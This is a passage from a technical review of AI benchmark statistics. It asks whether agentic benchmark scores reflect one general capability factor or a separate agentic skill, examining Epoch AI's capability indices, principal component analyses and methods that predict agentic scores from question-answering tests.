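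In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Epoch AI's Alexander Barry moved the index to a Bayesian version, which keeps the same curve and single dimension but gives a range of plausible values for every capability. The main change for agentic benchmarks is that each benchmark now has its own noise level s. The standard deviation of actual scores around a predicted score μ is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), so a benchmark with s = 0.10 has a typical error of 10 percentage points when the prediction is 50% and 6 points when it is 90%.

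A benchmark whose results don't match the rest gets a high noise level and counts for less in the estimates. If agentic benchmarks share a skill that the other benchmarks don't measure, the fit can only attribute it to this noise or to the models' estimated capabilities. The fit also assumes that the noise on different benchmarks is independent. If a model is unusually good at agentic work and has been tested mostly on agentic benchmarks, its ECI would be too high. The interval around it would also be too narrow, because the fit would treat several results with errors in the same direction as independent evidence.

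### Rank correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI also computed rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignore the exact scores. It used a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common, and reports the size of that set as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

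The artificial example of two pairs of tests used the same values, 0.79 within pairs and 0.68 between them. If the medians held for every pair of benchmarks, general capability would dominate here too, with modest structure beneath it.

However, none of the four categories is specific to agentic benchmarks. A test of coding agents that work for hours and a test of short programs would both count as coding, while a test of agents that operate a desktop would count as "other". The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 therefore reflects subject matter and doesn't show whether agentic benchmarks form a group.

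The individual correlations are also very uncertain. For a pair of benchmarks with only five models in common, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from well below zero to about 0.98. The median over many pairs is less uncertain, although the pairs are not independent because the same models appear in many of them.

Each benchmark's correlation with the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Epoch notes that high correlations are expected because the index is calculated from these same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had about seven scores per model, and a plain average of seven unrelated tests would correlate at 1/√7 ≈ 0.38 with each of them. Against that baseline, the median of 0.90 is strong evidence of a common dimension, while the lowest correlation, 0.46, is weak evidence. The same circularity affects any use of the ECI to test whether agentic performance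 depends on general capability, because the index includes agentic benchmarks.

The spread of release dates also affects how strongly tests correlate. METR, an organisation that measures time horizons, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and the order of such similar models is much less certain. Range restriction lowers correlations, so a wider range of ability raises them. By the formula used for Krakauer's release periods, two tests that correlate at 0.50 in one sample would correlate at 0.80 in a sample where ability is twice as spread out. A high correlation between METR's agentic tasks and a knowledge test may therefore be due in large part to the wide range of release dates.

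### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, was the first direct search for a second dimension in this table. Epoch ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. When a model had results under several reasoning settings, Epoch kept the best one, so each model counted once.

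PCA needs a complete table of scores, and Epoch's had gaps. Epoch filled each gap from the five models with the most similar scores, converting the scores to log-odds first and giving closer matches more weight. The filled-in values add no new information about the model. Because models resemble each other mainly in general capability, this tends to pull rarely used benchmarks towards the general pattern. It can also make two benchmarks falsely appear to form a group if they have scores for the same few models and most of their gaps are filled from those models.

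PC-1 captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. GPQA Diamond had the highest weight, at 0.30. The two coding-agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (0.23) and GSO-Bench (0.22), were near the bottom of the list Epoch printed. BALROG, which tests models on games, had a weight of 0.27, the same as two single-answer tests.

If Epoch rescaled the columns to equal variance, as is usual, these weights set upper limits on the loadings, because loadings on a component are proportional to the weights and cannot exceed 1. GPQA Diamond has a weight of 0.30 and SWE-bench Verified has 0.23, so SWE-bench Verified's loading is at most 0.23/0.30, or about 0.77. The limit for GSO-Bench is about 0.73. TheAgentCompany, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio environment are not on the printed list, which stops at a weight of 0.19, so none of them can load above about 0.63.

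By this measure, agentic benchmarks depend on the general dimension less than question-answering benchmarks do, and computer-use and office benchmarks depend on it less than coding-agent benchmarks do. Some of the difference may have other causes. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, also had a weight of only 0.19, probably because nearly all models at the time scored close to zero on it. In Haznitrama and colleagues' table, which had fewer and more similar benchmarks, the two agentic tests had loadings only slightly below the average.

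Half the variance is also much less than the 75% to 90% that PC-1 explained in several tables of mostly question-answering tests. Again assuming rescaled columns, a share of half implies an average correlation below 0.5, whereas Epoch's study of rank correlations found a median of 0.73. The two analyses selected different benchmarks. The correlation study required every pair of benchmarks to have five models in common, which favours widely used tests. The component analysis included rarely used tests, among them several of the agentic ones.

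Epoch judged the number of components by parallel analysis. PC-2 was on the borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. Seven benchmarks carried over 80% of the weight on PC-2, counting each weight squared:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight on PC-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Office work at a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer through the screen | 0.37 |
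| OSWorld | Operates a computer through the screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

All four benchmarks with large positive weights are agentic, as they would be if the component were an agentic factor, and they account for 54% of the squared weight. The analyst first said the component looked like strength at agentic tasks combined with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics, while a colleague who looked at the same table said it was Claude.

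The five models at the top of the component were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (two versions), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five at the bottom were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o (two versions) and o4-mini. The component therefore separates two companies as clearly as it separates two kinds of test, and the data don't show which difference it reflects. If agentic benchmarks correlate because of one developer's training, the number of independent cases behind the component is closer to the number of developers than to the number of models.

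Some weights on PC-2 must be negative, because PC-2 has to be uncorrelated with PC-1 and every weight on PC-1 is positive. A Claude model at the top of PC-2 is weaker at mathematics than other models of the same general capability, though it may still be good at it. Vision is a doubtful label, since OSWorld and OSUniverse also require a model to interpret images of a screen and both have positive weights.

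Ho and colleagues summarise the component as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. But neither SWE-bench Verified nor GSO-Bench is among the seven benchmarks, so their weights on PC-2 must lie between -0.26 and 0.26. The tests that define the component involve computer use and office or game tasks, although some of these also require writing code. The agentic benchmarks in this table do not seem to vary together as a single group.

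It is hard to judge how seriously to take a borderline component. The strong first component makes parallel analysis too strict, as in Krakauer's table, but filling in missing scores from similar models smooths the data and can enlarge the leading components. Epoch says PC-2 is not very significant statistically but thinks it fits Anthropic's known priorities. It reads PC-2 as slight evidence that developers have to work on some abilities separately.

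### Separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity

Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Since the component analysis, Epoch has added indices that show such specialisation, as described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160, and less well on everything else.

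This kind of gap is a residual on the ECI scale, averaged over a group of benchmarks. It slightly understates the specialisation, because the general index includes the domain's own benchmarks. The indices cannot be used to tell whether one domain is advancing faster than another, because the method scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general ECI.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models of most generations, including recent ones, score higher on the software index than on the general ECI. The shortfall in mathematics was larger for earlier models and may be closing, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both came within one point of their general ECI. The software advantage is unlikely to be chance because it recurs over several generations, but the negative weight for mathematics in the 2025 component may have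 reflected a temporary state of Anthropic's training.

By September 2026 the general and software indices disagreed about which model was best. Barry and Jaeho Lee reported the following values:

| Model | General ECI | Software index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics index. Under a one-dimensional model, a reversal like this could only be noise. Three points on the software index correspond to about 16 percentage points near the middle of the range on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and to about 6 on one as shallow as WeirdML. A gap of this size would matter to someone choosing a model for programming, but Epoch computes a domain index from as few as two benchmarks, so one unusual result can produce it.

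There is no agentic index. The software index comes closest, but it selects benchmarks by subject, so a model can score well on it by being good at programming, long tasks, or both.

The general table had almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* used about fifteen, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The later version adds 34 benchmarks and starts with a new fit of the enlarged table. Epoch still publishes the general ECI from the fit without those 34 benchmarks.

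The choice of benchmarks also affects the general index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the fit, even though the questions were the same. By the same logic, adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to about 40 others would shift the single dimension heavily towards cybersecurity. An agentic benchmark's loading on "general capability" therefore depends on how many agentic benchmarks the analyst includes. Including more makes the general factor more agentic and raises their loadings, even if the models stay the same.

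### A model with an agentic axis

At the end of August 2026, a Bayesian extension of the ECI replaced the single capability with four. The table included more benchmarks than Epoch's, and nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the AI models. In outline, the predicted score is

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where the four values of θ are the test-taker's abilities, the four values of a are the benchmark's loadings on them, d is the level that the weighted sum must reach for a score halfway between c and 1, and c is the score from guessing. All loadings must be positive.

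Because the terms are added together, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. A version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once might suit long tasks better, since one weakness can ruin an attempt. However, the fitting procedure never converged for that version.

Each axis in the extension is named after the benchmarks that draw on it and almost nothing else. The fluid intelligence axis covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and VPCT. The scientific knowledge and reasoning axis covers parts of GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of knowledge about dangerous biology and chemistry. The legacy question answering axis covers old, largely saturated tests such as OpenBookQA. GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, in which models work through long tasks instead of answering questions, define the agentic axis.

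This partly agrees with Epoch's component analysis, in which agentic benchmarks had positive weights on PC-2, while FrontierMath Tier 4 and VPCT had negative ones. Here, FrontierMath and VPCT instead define two other axes. The agreement is limited evidence because the two analyses share much of their data, but they used different methods and mostly different agentic benchmarks.

To compare versions, the developers predicted each score from a fit to all the others and added up the logarithms of the probability density that the model had given to the actual result. A higher total is better. The table shows how far each version fell short of the final one:

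| Version | Shortfall | Different sets of axes found |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1,000 ± 33 | 1 |
| Three axes, both added assumptions | 191 ± 14 | 2 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 109 ± 17 | 2 |
| Four axes, no added assumptions | 107 ± 18 | 2 |
| Four axes, both added assumptions | 0 | 1 |

Four axes predict held-out scores far better than one, and almost 900 of the 1,000 units of gain require no added assumptions. It's less clear how much of the gain reflects agentic ability. Average people find ARC-AGI easy and GPQA very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single axis cannot reproduce both patterns, so some of the gain must come from separating people from machines. Fitting AI models alone, with and without an agentic axis, would test the role of agentic ability more directly.

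The held-out scores were also easier to predict than a new model's scores would be. The table has a separate row for each model configuration, so when one score is held out, the fit may still include the same model's results at other effort settings. A fit with four abilities can capture quirks of a model already in the data that a fit with one ability cannot. The result shows that AI models and people have stable profiles, but it does not show that a new model's profile is predictable.

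The data are also sparse. Only 6% of the table is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without added assumptions, repeated runs on the same data produced two different sets of axes. The developers therefore required that more expert groups of people be at least as good as less expert ones on every axis. This alone did not resolve the disagreement, so they also assumed that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, tends to improve on the last, though the data can override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four axes.

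The agentic axis remained the least settled. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on it than the others did, by 2.7 units on average. Those four runs also moved 18 AI models, on this axis only. Nine were small models from 2023 and 2024, and nine were older models from 2022 and 2023. The two solutions fit the scores equally well and place the leading models similarly, so the uncertainty is mostly about models and people with few or no agentic results.

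An axis can also reflect when people ran the tests. The eight benchmarks that most purely define the legacy axis have no scores for any model released after mid-2024, and the extension describes the human lead on that axis as an artefact. The agentic axis could have the reverse problem, since its defining benchmarks are recent and hard. Running them on a few older models would help separate an agentic skill from a difference between generations of tests.

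Even if the agentic axis is real, there could also be a strong general factor, because the four abilities can correlate across models, as the two oblique factors in the artificial example did. SWE-Bench Pro could then have a high loading on the agentic axis and low loadings on the other three, yet still correlate highly with GPQA.

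## Predicting agentic scores from non-agentic benchmarks

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) note in *PACE* that running one model through an agentic benchmark can cost thousands of dollars and take days. Question-answering tests are far cheaper, so developers have a practical reason to predict agentic scores from them. Such predictions are also relevant to the general factor. If a new model's question-answering scores can predict its agentic score, the two kinds of score must have something in common, though it need not be general capability.

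### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. For a benchmark scored from 0 to 1, researchers often fit a curve of the form

ln(score / (1 − score)) = b log C + a

where C is the amount of computation used in training, or compute. Each model family needs its own a and b, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Most families come in only three to five sizes, which is very little data for a curve.

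Ruan and colleagues put a capability vector S between compute and the score. S consists of a model's values on the first three principal components of its standard benchmark scores. Leaving out a scaling constant that came out at 1 in most of their fits, the law has two parts:

S = θ log C + ν

score = σ(β·S + α)

The constants θ and ν differ between families, while the weights β and the constant α are the same for every model. Substituting the first line into the second gives the ordinary scaling law, with b = β·θ and a = β·ν + α.

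So under the law, a developer's methods can affect the final score only through S. Suppose one model family needs ten times as much compute as another to reach β·S + α = 1. The law predicts a score of 73% for both at that point. If one does much better on agentic tasks, either S leaves out something that affects agentic performance or the harnesses differ.

Because S comes from published scores, the method also works for models whose compute is secret. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used it to predict scores on two agentic benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, each a collection of varied tasks. They computed S from seven standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They held out the top 10% of models on each agentic benchmark (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard) and fitted the curve to the rest, which scored more than 10% lower. They report that the curve predicted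 the held-out scores accurately and that HumanEval had much of the weight in the prediction.

Close predictions for one or two models are weak evidence that a method is accurate. A method that gives a close prediction for only 22% of strong models would still get two out of two right about 5% of the time. The AgentBoard result is weaker evidence, since a method that works for only 5% of models would get one out of one right equally often. GPT-4 appears in both tests, so the three predictions cover only two models. The curves were also fitted to few models, though each has at least four constants. If 10% came to two models on one benchmark and one on the other, there were roughly 20 and 10 models in total.

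The test is evidence against the possibility that agentic ability jumps or stalls once models pass a certain level. It was also slightly harder than it looks, because models picked for their high actual scores tend to be ones that beat expectations, so a fair prediction should come out a little low. But GPT-4 led on almost everything at the time, so any rising curve would have ranked it first. The test also included no two models of similar general ability, so it leaves open whether S can be used to distinguish between such models.

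On tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, S extrapolated from weak to strong models much better than compute did. Kearns describes this as a general advantage of observational scaling laws, but Ruan and colleagues could not check it on the agentic benchmarks because the developers of the proprietary models had not published how much compute they used.

### Forecasts from release dates

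Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast the benchmark scores of models that did not yet exist. Since such models have no existing scores to use as inputs, the researchers used six methods that started from either release date or training compute. From each input, they predicted the benchmark score either directly or by first predicting one of two measures of general capability, PC-1 or Elo (the model's Chatbot Arena rating).

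In the two-step routes, the first step fits a straight line to frontier models only, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. The second step fits an S-shaped curve to all models.

They tested the routes on 38 models and six non-agentic benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and a set of hard mathematics problems. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted on the first group to predict the second, then fitted on the first two to predict the third, and so on. For the S-shaped curve alone, the root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.068 when predicting from PC-1, 0.080 from Elo, 0.102 from compute and 0.146 from release date. They left the target benchmark out when computing PC-1, so PC-1 did not already include the scores it was used to predict. A single general score therefore predicted later models' question-answering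 results with a typical error of about 7 percentage points.

The errors for the complete routes cover frontier models only:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the worst predictor in the first test but the best starting point in the second. This is probably because small, weak models come out all the time, so release date predicts the capability of the best model at the time much better than that of models in general. There are few frontier models, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that these errors are noisy.

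None of this involved an agentic benchmark. For the agentic forecasts they went from release date to Elo to score, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, using a simple harness with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. This gave a "low-elicitation" forecast. For the "high-elicitation" forecast they added the best results on public leaderboards, where teams had tuned their harnesses to the benchmark. The forecasts for January 2026 were:

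| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is far above the low forecast and somewhat below the high one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too conservative, because they fitted them mostly to models from before training for long chains of reasoning became widespread. They expected the high-elicitation score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a wide 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

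The harness made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. Its Elo and PC-1 were the same in both, so no measure of the model's general capability can explain the roughly 29-point gap.

These forecasts are also weak evidence for a general factor because the models' release dates are so spread out. Even if conversation and agentic work were separate abilities that developers happened to improve at a steady pace, Elo would still forecast agentic scores quite well.

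### Filling in the gaps in a score table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, treat prediction as a matter of completing a table. Theirs has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, agentic ones among them, and 23% of its cells are filled. Their method, BenchPress, takes log-odds of the percentage scores, rescales each benchmark and predicts

score of model m on benchmark b = overall mean + offset of m + offset of b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

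where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark.

They describe a model's scores as largely determined by "just two numbers". That figure comes from a simpler method, which predicted hidden scores most accurately with two factors. BenchPress itself uses three numbers per model. One is an offset, equal to the model's average rescaled score, so it works like a general factor on which every benchmark has the same loading. The other two adjust for the model's relative strengths and weaknesses.

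For each model, they hid half of the known scores and predicted them from the other half and the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points. When two models' actual scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for all pairs, including near-ties. Some errors were much larger than the median, and the error varied about 40-fold from model to model.

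A stricter test covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. Each model's scores were predicted using only older models and a few of its own scores. The reported median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this drop occurs because the known scores are counted as errors of zero. A typical model in the table has 31 scores. If ten are known, the median of all 31 errors is the sixth smallest of the 21 errors on the predicted scores, which understates the typical error. With five known scores, it is the eleventh smallest of 26, which is closer to the true median, so the 4.8 figure is more trustworthy than the 2.6.

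The evidence on how well this works for agentic benchmarks is indirect, because the errors pool all kinds of test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest of the table and got GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, a competitive programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. None is agentic, and together they gave a median error of 3.9 points. That figure again counts the error on known scores as zero, and the five were chosen using the same table they were tested on. The sixth choice was Terminal-Bench 2.0, so an agentic test did add information that the first five lacked. SWE-bench Verified correlated strongly with competition mathematics, and the Terminal-Bench versions showed a similar but noisier trend.

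In another test, they removed every other benchmark in the target's category before predicting the target's score. If agentic benchmarks shared a large factor of their own, this should make predictions of agentic scores worse. Across 43 benchmarks of all categories, prediction error did not change significantly (p = 0.83 for percentage error and 0.73 for error in points). This is some evidence against a large agentic factor, but pooling all the categories could hide worse predictions on the agentic benchmarks. Removing benchmarks that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more, regardless of category, did make predictions worse.

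The second component of the completed table is similarly mixed. Like Epoch's "Claudiness" component, it separates Claude from other models, and four of the five models at the top are Claude models. But in Epoch's analysis the agentic benchmarks were on Claude's side and research mathematics was on the other. Here the agentic benchmarks are split, with two web-search benchmarks and CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, at the opposite end from Claude, next to competition mathematics.

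Most of the scores come from developers' own publications, and developers choose which results to report. These tests hide only published scores, so the predictions may be less accurate for results that developers leave out. Given five similar models as examples, GPT-5.5 predicted hidden scores with a median error of 3.5 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it could not. It may have remembered some of the scores.

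*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses the table and three other score tables to test a general-purpose model that fills in missing entries without further training.

### Predicting from selected questions

Song and colleagues predict agentic scores directly from individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. They ran 14 models on 19 non-agentic benchmarks with nearly 60,000 questions in total. The four agentic targets were SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, where bug reports include images; SWT-bench, where a model writes tests that expose a bug; and GAIA, whose questions require browsing and other tools. Every model ran in the same harness on the agentic tests, which removes the largest source of error in Pimpale and colleagues' data. The models also came out within about a year of one another, so a shared upward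 trend can't explain much of the result.

PACE picks 100 items for each target using two lists. The first contains the items whose scores have the strongest rank correlations, positive or negative, with the target score across the models. For the second, PACE reduces the table of item scores to a few dimensions, much as principal component analysis does, and computes each item's leverage, which measures how much the item contributes to those dimensions. It then ranks items by leverage times correlation. Finally, it predicts the target score from each list by linear regression and takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

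An agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a model's score on it is uncertain. Song and colleagues therefore bootstrapped the scores. They drew tasks from the target benchmark at random with replacement, recomputed every model's score, and repeated this many times. They then fitted the regression to all the resampled scores together.

To test the method, they left out one model at a time, used the other 13 to select the items and fit the regression, and then predicted the left-out model's score.

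| Target | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

PACE ranked 84% of model pairs correctly, at around a hundredth of the cost of running a comparably informative sample of the agentic tasks. Using more items reduced the mean error only slightly, from 4.0 points with 25 items to 3.3 with 400.

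PACE's predictions have the smallest error on SWE-bench Verified but rank the models least accurately there, which suggests that the 14 models scored close together. The error of 2.1 points should be compared with the error from guessing the average score every time. The ordinary correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61, so the typical error is at best √(1 − 0.61²) = 0.79 times that of guessing the average. Guessing would therefore have missed by roughly 2.6 points, and PACE removed about a fifth of that error. On SWT-bench, where the correlation was 0.78, the same calculation gives a reduction of over a third, even though the error in points is larger.

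With 14 models, a rank correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation of 0.39 without bootstrapping isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

The size of that gap is puzzling, because bootstrapping should change almost nothing in a plain linear regression. Minimising squared error over many resampled scores gives the same weights as fitting to their average, which is close to the original score. However, the regression in PACE also penalises large weights, and stacking many copies of the data reduces the penalty's influence. The improvement may come from this weaker penalty instead of from better handling of noise. Either way, a result that moves from 0.39 to 0.67 with a change in the fitting procedure is fragile.

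*APTBench* (2025) disagrees most clearly with all of this. It compares scores on five older tests (MMLU, BBH, EvalPlus, GSM8K and MATH) with scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and two versions of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. Most of the correlations were weak and negative. The paper concludes that general benchmarks are a poor guide to agentic potential, and that general benchmarks and agentic tasks require distinct skills.

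Range restriction alone cannot explain negative correlations, because it pushes the correlation between two tests of one factor towards zero but never below it. Chance can push it below zero when there are few models. The choice of models can too, because if a sample contains only models that are about equally good overall, those that are better at agentic work must be worse at something else. The older tests are also close to saturated for strong models, so small differences on them mean little. PACE's pool also includes MMLU, but PACE could skip the uninformative questions and keep those that still separated the models.

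### What accurate prediction leaves open

This freedom to choose items is also why PACE's accuracy doesn't show that a general factor explains its predictions. Suppose an agentic score depends on general capability g, a narrower agentic skill s, and noise. Some ordinary test items will also depend on s, perhaps only slightly. Ranking items by their correlation with the agentic score favours those that reflect the same mixture of g and s, so the selected set can predict the score well even if g alone would not.

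In the earlier example with two pairs of tests, g explained 68% of the variance in an agentic score and s another 11%. Predictions based on exact values of g would correlate with the agentic score at √0.68 = 0.82. Adding exact values of s would raise the correlation to √0.79 = 0.89. PACE's average rank correlation of 0.81, from 14 models, is compatible with predictions based on g alone or on both g and s.

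An item can also carry information about s without requiring any agentic skill. If one developer trains heavily on both software tasks and images of web pages, questions about web pages will help identify that developer's models and so predict how well they fix bugs. Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are text only, yet 63 of the 100 items PACE chose for it came from two visual benchmarks. Song and colleagues say these items were chosen because they separate the leading models especially sharply.

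Chance also affects which items are selected. An item that exactly six of the 13 training models get right separates the models perfectly if those six are either the best or the worst on the target. These are two of the 1,716 possible sets of six, so if all 60,000 items were of this kind and had nothing to do with the target, about 70 would still separate the models perfectly. This easily leads to overfitting. Song and colleagues found that the lasso, a standard method that selects items and fits weights in one step, reproduced the known SWE-bench Verified scores with an error of 0.00 points, but its predictions for left-out models had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with their actual scores.

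PACE successfully predicts agentic scores for models that were left out when its non-agentic test items were chosen. Items that matched agentic scores only by chance would not help with these models, so this is good evidence that agentic and non-agentic scores share real information. It doesn't show how much of that information reflects general capability.

An agentic score also depends partly on factors that non-agentic benchmarks can't measure. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts whether an agent will solve a particular coding task. It treats the model and the harness as separate inputs and adds features of the task, drawn from the problem statement, the tests, the correct solution and the surrounding code. Adding the task features improved the predictions. PACE's errors of 2 to 6 points are for models run in the same harness, and would probably be larger if each developer used its own.

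Weak models pose a different problem, since a score of zero on a hard benchmark doesn't show how close a model came to solving any of the tasks. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models hints. Capability and the amount of help together predicted accuracy better than capability alone. For an agentic task, the hint could be the first part of a successful run, which the model would then have to finish. The ranking experiments so far use only tasks with a single response.

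A direct test of the general factor would be to predict each held-out model's agentic score twice, once from a single general score and once from that score plus the selected items. If adding the items didn't improve the predictions, the general score would be enough to make them. Any improvement would measure how much of the predictable part of agentic performance the general score doesn't account for.

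## A structural and a predictive test on the same leaderboard

Zhu (2026) came close to making this comparison in *One Capability or Many?*, a study from August. Zhu predicted agentic scores separately from a single average and from several factors, and also ran a conventional factor analysis on the same data. The two tests led to opposite conclusions about whether the agentic benchmarks measure anything the other benchmarks don't.

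The scores come from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under common conditions, so differences between developers' harnesses cannot distort the results. Zhu kept 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, but only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve. Zhu did not fill in missing scores, and nearly all the results come from those 96 configurations.

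Four of the twelve are what Zhu calls economic benchmarks, tests meant to resemble paid professional work or multi-step tool use. One is GDPval, in which models do professional tasks and judges compare their work in pairs. The other three are Terminal-Bench v2.1 and two versions of τ-Bench, called τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking.

The other eight include GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and tests of scientific programming, long documents and instruction following. They also include Terminal-Bench Hard, which is agentic. The original plan counted it as economic, but Zhu moved it to the scientific coding group and disclosed the change.

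Few configurations had complete scores because three of the economic tests were new. Artificial Analysis (2026) had announced Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking and a new version of GDPval three weeks before the snapshot. The first two replaced Terminal-Bench Hard and a version of τ²-Bench, so the table contains both old and new versions of the same suites. This overlap makes it easier to find a separate factor.

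### Four hypotheses

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses with numerical thresholds before the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | First factor holds over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| 2a. The first factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and less of any other factor | 50.5% | Supported |
| 2b. Removing the date trend weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not supported |
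| 3. Economic benchmarks form a factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40, and more than on any other | One factor kept in all | Not supported |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks benefit | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Supported |

According to file timestamps, Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard, though the scores were already public by then. Zhu deposited the plan publicly only afterwards and acknowledges that file timestamps are weaker evidence than a registry timestamp. The plan did not specify which kind of regression to use for the fourth hypothesis, and that choice affected the result.

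### One factor or three

PC-1 explains 79.4% of the total variance, with an eigenvalue of 9.53. The second eigenvalue is 0.91, below the 1.57 threshold from parallel analysis. Kaiser's rule and the scree plot also support keeping one factor. Every correlation is positive, the average rank correlation is 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlate with the others almost as strongly as with one another.

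As in the smaller artificial tables, parallel analysis could miss a real group here. Suppose the benchmarks correlate at 0.79 within each of two groups, the four economic benchmarks and the other eight, and at 0.68 between the groups. PC-1 would explain 76% of the variance, close to the actual figure, and the second eigenvalue would be 0.79, too small for parallel analysis to count as a second factor. On the real data, the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity, selected four factors.

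Zhu also forced a three-factor solution after removing the release-date trend, as an exploratory step that none of the rules supported. An oblique rotation gave these loadings:

| Benchmark | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (economic) | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval (economic) | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| τ³-Banking (economic) | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench (economic) | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
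| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge, with a penalty for invented answers) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

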